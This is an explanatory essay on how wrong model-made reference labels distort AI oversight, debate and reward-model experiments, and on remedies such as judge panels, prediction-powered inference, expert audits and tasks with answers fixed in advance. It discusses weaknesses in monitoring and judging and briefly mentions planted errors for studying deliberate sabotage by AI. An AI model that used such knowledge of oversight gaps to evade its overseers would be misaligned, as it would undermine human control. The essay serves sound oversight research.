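No published oversight or reward-model experiment appears to have scored the same verdicts against both expert labels and a model's labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) observed that researchers had studied wrong labels much more in training data than in test data. A few oversight and reward-model studies provide partial evidence of how wrong labels affect results.

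Burns and colleagues found that strong models often agreed with their weak supervisors at a rate noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. If the supervisor's answers were used as the reference labels, a perfect model would score exactly the supervisor's accuracy, so these imperfect models would have outscored a perfect one.

They also tested two ways of choosing when to stop training on language tasks. Stopping when accuracy against the correct labels was highest gave a PGR 10 percentage points higher than stopping according to the weak supervisor's labels. Using the model-made labels therefore meant selecting a worse version of the strong model. Some of the difference may be luck, because the best of several noisy test scores tends to overstate the model's true accuracy.

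*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that using several judges can change whether a result is significant. Ten judges compared preferred and rejected responses in samples of 100 pairs. In one category, the difference was significant in 79% of samples when the test counted every vote as a separate observation, but in only 52% when it counted each pair once. Both tests used the same reference labels, so wrong labels don't explain the gap. But a researcher who treats a panel of model references as independent evidence could make the same mistake.

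The closest case in research on debate involves faulty software tests rather than reference labels made by a model. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. They had found broken tests in 171 tasks and ambiguous instructions in 208. Repairing the benchmark raised the judges' accuracy by 20 to 25 percentage points. Some repairs also changed the instructions, so the gain doesn't come from better labels alone.

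In one task, the instructions were to produce one entry per day between two dates, including both dates. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten entries, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge correctly accepted them. Both programs failed the test, so the judge's verdicts counted as errors.

Faulty tests may also have affected the comparison between protocols. Elasky and Nakasako found that judges accepted 90% of failing solutions after a debate and 30% when shown only the solutions. In the February post, they say this happened on a repaired version of the benchmark and attribute it to judges who are too easily persuaded. But in a May paper, Elasky and colleagues attribute the same two figures to faulty instructions and tests in the original version.

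The two accounts have opposite implications for debate. If the failing programs were really wrong, debate misled the judge, but if many of them were right, a high acceptance rate could mean debate helped the judge recognise good programs. Both debaters' solutions passed in 82% of rounds, so failures were uncommon and faulty tests could have caused a large share of them. Even the repaired version may have had many faults, because a later review flagged problems in 646 of the original 1,140 tasks.

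Elasky and colleagues later moved to other datasets, and debate then beat consultancy for three of five pairs of models. They had also changed the models and the form of debate, so better labels may not explain the result. In their June 2026 update, they write that machine-generated correctness labels were often wrong. They dropped three datasets, including BigCodeBench, because of poor answer quality, and greatly improved the labels of a fourth before using it.

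## Finding and repairing unreliable labels

Some remedies for bad labels need only more calls to a model, while others need many hours of expert time or a new task. In rough order of effort, a researcher can look for warning signs, drop suspect items, correct the average with a sample of expert labels, have experts check every label, or choose a task whose answers don't depend on anyone's judgment. The remedies that take the least effort work best on easy items.

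### Disagreement among models

The simplest warning sign is a second model that gives a different label. When there are only two possible labels, the second model disagrees with a wrong reference label only if it is right, so this check gets weaker as items get harder.

In the earlier set of 1,000 items, the reference is right on 98% of the easy items, 90% of the medium ones and 55% of the hard ones. An equally accurate second model with independent errors would disagree with nearly all of the 14 wrong labels on easy items and 18 of the 20 on medium items, but only about 25 of the 45 on hard items. It would also disagree with about 25 correct labels on the hard items.

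The most encouraging result for this method comes from *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), which labelled 12,726 product descriptions in four languages. A language model wrote each description to fit an intended label, so that the text would support a stated value (such as the colour silver), contradict it or leave it open. Seven models, each with three prompts, then voted on the label. An expert settled the 11% of cases where the majority disagreed with the intended label.

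For the other 89%, an expert audited a sample of 400 labels. None of the 100 labels with unanimous votes needed correction, compared with 12 of the 300 with mixed votes. A second expert, who could not see the votes or the first expert's verdicts, would have overturned none of the unanimous labels and five of the mixed ones.

Finding no errors in 100 labels is still compatible with an error rate of up to 3%. The audited labels had also been checked by confirming that the majority vote matched the intended label, which a researcher who has only the models' votes couldn't do.

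The large number of judges doesn't explain the result either, since Scarinci and colleagues estimate that the 21 votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The task probably matters more, because everything a judge needs is in a short text. A single judge was right 88% of the time on average, so all seven models will rarely misread a description in the same way.

*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) found a similar pattern when eleven models judged answers to questions about images. These judges were also given the correct answer to compare against. Their majority verdict matched the human verdict 99.1% of the time when they were unanimous and 94.8% when they were split.

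The choice of models somewhat affects how often they share errors. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, judges from different companies shared errors about as often as judges from the same company. Combining frontier and open-weight judges provided the most independent information.

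### When every model gives the same wrong answer

Let $g$ be the share of items on which all the models are right and $f$ the share on which they all give the same wrong answer. The share of unanimous labels that are wrong is then

$$\frac{f}{f+g}$$

On easy items, $g$ is large and $f$ is close to zero. As items get harder, $g$ falls, and $f$ can rise if the models tend to give the same wrong answer.

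Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tested how often a model's unanimous answers to medical questions are wrong. They had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, answer each question eight times. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, all eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and the agreed answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On the expert-level questions of MedXpertQA, where the model did little better than guessing, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

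These are repeated answers from one small model, and their agreement is a weaker test than agreement among different models. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers each solve the same problems once. The four never all gave the same wrong answer to any of the 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The panel also chose the right answer more often than a single model that voted over its own repeated attempts (57% compared with 37% on the 30 problems from 2024).

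The panel did worse on multiple-choice questions. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 3.0% of GPQA Diamond and 14.3% of a sample from MMLU-Pro. These are shares of all items, so the error rate among unanimous labels is higher. The panel's most common answer was right on 45.8% of the MMLU-Pro sample, so all four models were right on at most 45.8% of it and unanimous on at most 60.1% (45.8 + 14.3). At least about 24% of their unanimous labels were therefore wrong (14.3 / 60.1).

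Liu's multiple-choice results may be unreliable. The panel scored only 37% on GPQA Diamond, far below what models of this kind usually score, so the test may have failed to count some correct answers. The difference between multiple-choice and numerical questions is still plausible, since wrong answers often match by accident when they come from a short list but rarely when they are numbers.

| Task | Who agreed | Unanimous labels that were wrong |
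|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions (Scarinci and colleagues) | 7 models, 3 prompts each | 0 of 100 audited |
| Matching an answer to a reference (*Composition, Not Conversation*) | 11 models | 0.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 9 models | 9.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (Liu) | 4 models | At least 7.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (Liu) | 4 models | At least 24% |
| MedQA (Wang and colleagues) | 8 answers from one model | 13.4% |
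| MedXpertQA (Wang and colleagues) | 8 answers from one model | 79.0% |

The models and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but unanimity was most reliable where the judges only had to match texts. A researcher can't assume that the *SynthAVE* result holds for graduate-level questions.

Dissent among models can warn that their majority vote is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including about nine tenths of the 15.7% that the majority got wrong.

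The dissent helps identify labels to check, but it doesn't show which label is right. It also leads to many unnecessary checks, as in the cybersecurity audit, where most of the disputed labels were correct. More elaborate voting rules don't solve this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that weighting the judges by accuracy, even when the correct labels were available, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a panel of equally accurate judges with independent errors.

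### Repeated answers and stated confidence

Asking the reference model the same question again takes even less effort than asking another model. Varying answers make the label doubtful, but consistent answers are only weak evidence that it is correct, because a model that has learned something false will repeat it.

Zhang and Martinez estimate that, on the easier half of VerifyBench, even an unlimited number of verdicts from one grader would be worth less than two independent verdicts. On the harder half, with no reference answer to compare against, none of their seven graders accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones. Taking the majority of ten verdicts from such a grader would only make its mistakes look more certain. The graders were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, but stronger graders could have the same problem on questions hard enough for them.

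Wang and colleagues tried to find wrong answers among the unanimous ones. Their system searches for documents that support a different answer, then has the model answer eight more times with those documents in view. This changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. A change is therefore evidence that the original answer was wrong, but most wrong answers did not change.

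They combined this test with a measure of how well the eight written justifications supported one another. They then used questions with known answers to set a threshold, which let them accept about 55% of the unanimous MedQA answers with an error rate of 9.0%, down from 13.4%. At those rates, about 19% of the remaining answers would be wrong, so an expert who checked them would mostly be confirming correct labels. The threshold also depends on having known answers to questions like the ones being labelled, which the researcher lacks for the hardest questions.

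A model's stated confidence is weaker evidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, models were often highly confident in wrong answers. When Zhang and Martinez asked graders to rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5, the ratings correlated with the graders' errors at only 0.18 to 0.31.

### Dropping the doubtful items

Once a researcher has a list of suspect labels, the easiest response is to remove the items they belong to. The remaining labels will usually be more accurate, but the set will contain fewer hard items.

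Suppose the researcher keeps only the items on which several models agree. The models are equally accurate, and their errors are independent:

| Items | Full set | Kept if two models agree | Wrong among those | Kept if five models agree | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 673 | Under 0.1% | 633 | Near 0% |
| Medium | 200 | 164 | 1.2% | 118 | Near 0% |
| Hard | 100 | 50 | 40% | 7 | 27% |
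| All | 1,000 | 887 | 2.5% | 758 | 0.2% |

With two models, the overall error rate falls from 7.9% to 2.5%, but half of the hard items are gone, and 40% of the labels on the remaining hard items are still wrong. With five models, the overall error rate is almost zero, but only seven hard items remain. If the models share errors, more of the remaining hard labels will be wrong.

This can remove the effect that the experiment was meant to detect. Suppose assistance raises the overseer's accuracy on hard items from 50% to 90% and has no effect on the others. Accuracy then rises by 4 points across the full set. Even if every remaining label is correct, it rises by only 2.3 points across the set kept by two models and by less than 0.4 points across the set kept by five, so a reader would conclude that assistance hardly helps.

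Dropping items that the experts can't settle has a similar effect if those items are harder than average. This seems to have happened with FrontierMath, where the correction removed a much larger share of Tier 4 than of the easier tiers.

A researcher who drops items should report how many came from each difficulty stratum and limit the conclusions to the kind of items that remain. For binary labels, it also helps to score the dropped items twice, once counting the overseer as right on all of them and once counting the overseer as wrong on all of them. If the main result holds both times, the doubtful labels can't have caused it.

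### Correcting the average with a sample of true labels

If experts can label only some of the items, their labels can correct the overseer's average score without anyone finding the individual errors. The standard method is prediction-powered inference. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) explains the method and proves how much it can reduce the number of expert labels needed.

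Suppose an overseer gives verdicts on 1,100 items and a model provides reference labels for all of them.

1. The researcher picks 100 items at random, and experts label them.
2. On the other 1,000 items, the overseer matches the model's labels 73% of the time.
3. On the 100 sampled items, the overseer matches the model's labels on 74 and the experts' labels on 80. The model's labels therefore understate its accuracy by 6 points.
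4. The researcher adds this difference to the score from step 2, which gives an estimate of 79%.

In symbols, let $\tilde s$ be an item's score (1 or 0) by the model's label and $s$ its score by the expert's label. With $N$ items that only the model labelled and $n$ items that both labelled, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde s_j\right)$$

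The method requires only that the expert labels are correct and the sample is random. It doesn't assume that the model's errors are rare, independent of the overseer's, or evenly spread across difficulty levels.

The margin of error depends on how often the two scores differ. Suppose the model's labels wrongly lower the overseer's score on eight sampled items and wrongly raise it on two. The corrected estimate then has a 95% margin of about 6.7 points. The 100 expert labels alone would give an estimate of 80% with a margin of 7.8 points. Combining the two estimates with the best weights reduces the margin to 5.6 points, which would take about 194 expert labels to match if they were used alone.

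On hard items, this benefit almost disappears. Suppose the overseer is still right on 80% of the items but the reference is wrong on 45%, and their errors are independent. The basic correction now has a margin of 12.4 points, much wider than the 7.8 points from averaging the expert labels. The best weighting gives the model's labels almost no influence and leaves the margin at 7.8 points. The estimate for the hard items is still valid, but nearly all of the information comes from the expert labels.

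Dorner and colleagues show that this limit applies to more than one method. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the score from the model's labels and the true score. For methods that are right on average and use only these scores, the model's labels can multiply the value of each true label by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Their main theorem concerns judges that are no better than the model they evaluate. If the judge's scores agree with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 and the multiplier is at most 2. The researcher still needs at least half as many true labels as without the judge, however many labels the judge provides.

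In an oversight experiment with binary verdicts, the theorem applies whenever the overseer is at least as accurate as the reference. The saving in true labels can be much smaller than half. If both are right on 80% of the items and their errors are independent, 100 true labels combined with the reference's labels give at most the precision of 136 true labels alone. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when the best current models judged much weaker ones. The theorem does not cover tasks in which judging is much easier than answering.

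Corrected averages also can't show which individual labels are wrong. Zhang and Martinez gave a statistical model the true labels for 10% of the items. In the seven cases where the grader accepted correct answers no more often than wrong ones, the average error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 27 points to 4. A random sample would have helped somewhat less, because theirs was chosen to include the right proportions of correct and wrong answers. Even with these labels, the model ranked individual items worse than chance, so a researcher who wants to read through an overseer's mistakes on hard items still needs experts to label those items.

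### One correction rate for every item

Some researchers use a simpler correction based on a single agreement rate. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, trained a small model to grade answers by using labels from a larger one, Nemotron-Super-v1.5. People agreed with the larger model's labels on 97.5% of 3,212 checks. To estimate accuracy against human labels, the paper gives the formula

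$$A_H = (2g-1)A_S + (1-g)$$

Here $A_S$ is the accuracy against the model-made labels, $A_H$ is the accuracy against human labels, and $g$ is the rate at which the two kinds of label agree. The formula assumes that a grader is equally likely to match a model-made label whether that label is right or wrong.

Suppose an overseer scores 74% against labels that are right 90% of the time. The formula gives a true accuracy of 69%. It assumes that the overseer matches 74% of the wrong labels, and so shares most of the reference's errors. That may be reasonable for a small grader trained on the same model's labels. If the overseer's errors are independent of the reference's, as in the first example of the previous section, the true accuracy is 80%. The first correction lowers the score and the second raises it, and we can't tell from the agreement rate which one is right.

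Even the right kind of correction fails if it uses one error rate for all items. In the set of 1,000 items, the reference is wrong on 7.9% overall but on 45% of the hard ones. Suppose again that assistance raises accuracy on the hard items from 50% to 90%, which raises true overall accuracy by 4 points. If errors are independent within each difficulty level, wrong labels shrink the measured gain on hard items from 40 points to 4, and the measured overall gain to 0.4 points.

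Correcting for an average error rate of 7.9% means dividing the 0.4 points by 0.842, which gives a gain of about 0.5. Using the hard items' own error rate would recover the full 4 points, but it would also multiply the random error on those items by ten. The single rate fails because the reference's accuracy and the overseer's chance of matching it both change with difficulty, so the two can't be independent over the whole set.

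A single rate may do little harm in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. The larger model had the correct answers when it made its labels, and its agreement with people varied only from 96.3% to 99.4% across 15 datasets. Two of the highest agreement rates were on difficult competition problems. The same formula would be far less safe for labels from a model that had to solve the problems itself.

### Having experts check the model's answers

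Checking every reference answer takes more work than checking a sample, but it lets researchers correct individual labels. Krumdick and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers worked about as well as human-written solutions once people had confirmed they were correct. Researchers can therefore have a model draft the references and ask experts to approve or replace them.

Checking the model's answers and replacing only the wrong ones saves the most time where the model is usually right. Suppose an expert needs 15 minutes to check a solution and an hour to write one, roughly the time Krumdick and colleagues spent on each new question. If the model is right on 98 of 100 easy items, checking takes 25 hours and replacing the two wrong answers takes two more, compared with 100 hours to write all the solutions.

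Checking 100 hard items and replacing 45 wrong answers takes 70 hours in total. If each check takes 45 minutes because the expert has to follow a long argument, the total rises to 120 hours, and writing the solutions from scratch would be faster. The successful test of verified answers also covered only questions that GPT-4o had got right. When a model gets a question wrong, the expert has no correct answer to approve.

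Experts can also approve wrong answers. Suppose they catch 80% of the model's mistakes on the hard items and reject 10% of its correct answers. They will approve about 58 answers, of which nine, or 15%, are wrong. That is much lower than 45%, but still far too high for a gold standard.

More experts help, but the gains are limited. If each expert is right on 70% of yes-or-no verdicts and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a majority vote of five 84%. Labeling then costs three or five times as much, and the gain may be smaller if the experts learned from the same textbooks and share errors.

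Experts can disagree even when they have a correct solution to compare with. The three analysts in the study by Krumdick and colleagues had one, but they all gave the same verdict in only 54% of cases. Experts would probably disagree more often without a correct solution, on questions near the limit of their competence.

Researchers should let experts answer "unsure" and should report how many labels remain undecided. In the *SynthAVE* audit, the expert was unsure about six of the 400 labels, so the error rate was between 3.0% and 4.5%. On hard items the range could be much wider. If experts confirm 50 of 100 labels, reject 30 and can't decide on 20, the reference's accuracy is between 50% and 70%.

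Experts may also defer to an answer they have already seen. Having them write their own answer first reduces this risk but loses much of the time saved. In *SynthAVE*, the expert who worked without seeing the votes overturned fewer labels than the one who saw the majority's choice, so deference doesn't seem to have hidden errors there. But that task was easy for people, and experts have more reason to defer when they are unsure.

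### Tasks with answers fixed in advance

The most thorough remedy is to choose or build a task in which a procedure, rather than a person or model, determines the correct label. The researcher may have to create new items, but the labels can then stay accurate as the items get harder for the overseer.

Choosing the label before creating the item isn't enough to make the label reliable if a language model creates the item. In *SynthAVE*, the model was given the intended label for each description, but Scarinci and colleagues estimate that only 90.5% of the descriptions matched it. When the description was supposed to contradict the stated value, the label was right at most 79.3% of the time. The model may, for example, have written a description that didn't mention the value instead of one that contradicted it.

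| What fixes the label | Questions it can answer | Questions it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Can the overseer tell valid mathematical claims from false ones? | Can the overseer judge work that no one can state formally? |
| Executable tests | Can the overseer tell whether a program behaves as required? | Can the overseer judge design, or failures that the tests miss? |
| A known answer or a planted error | Can the overseer find this kind of error? | Can the overseer find the errors that models make naturally? |
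| Information withheld from the overseer | Can the overseer judge a model that has seen more? | Can the overseer judge a model that is more skilled? |

**Formal proofs** checked in Lean give reliable labels at any level of difficulty. An experiment could show overseers an ordinary written argument for a claim that Lean has already confirmed or refuted. The label for the claim would be certain, but the argument could still contain a mistake, so the label wouldn't show whether an overseer was right to reject the argument. The method also leaves out claims that no one has proved or disproved, which are often the hardest ones. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question.

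**Executable tests** suit experiments on code and can label thousands of programs with little effort. They check only the behaviour that someone thought to test. The tests can also be wrong, as some in BigCodeBench were, but a researcher can inspect and repair a faulty test more easily than a model's unexplained verdict.

A researcher can start from a **known answer** and build the question from it, for instance by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors, or by inserting an error into a correct proof. Inserting errors suits experiments on deliberate sabotage, where someone has also planted the flaw. It works less well for ordinary mistakes, because a planted error may be easier to spot than one a strong model makes while reasoning consistently from a false step. The original proof also has to be correct, or an overseer who finds a real error in it will lose points.

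**Withholding information** from the overseer can make a question hard for them without making it hard for whoever supplies the labels. In the timed reading test that Bowman and colleagues used, participants could find a question very difficult even though any careful reader with enough time could confirm the answer. The reference labels can therefore be accurate even on the items the overseer finds hardest, which is rarely possible when the difficulty comes from a lack of skill.

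When an overseer lacks only information, an assistant can help by quoting the right passage, which the overseer will understand at once. An overseer who lacks the skill to follow an argument may still be unable to judge it after seeing every relevant fact. Good results from experiments that withhold information from the overseer are therefore only indirect evidence about oversight of models that reason better than their overseers.
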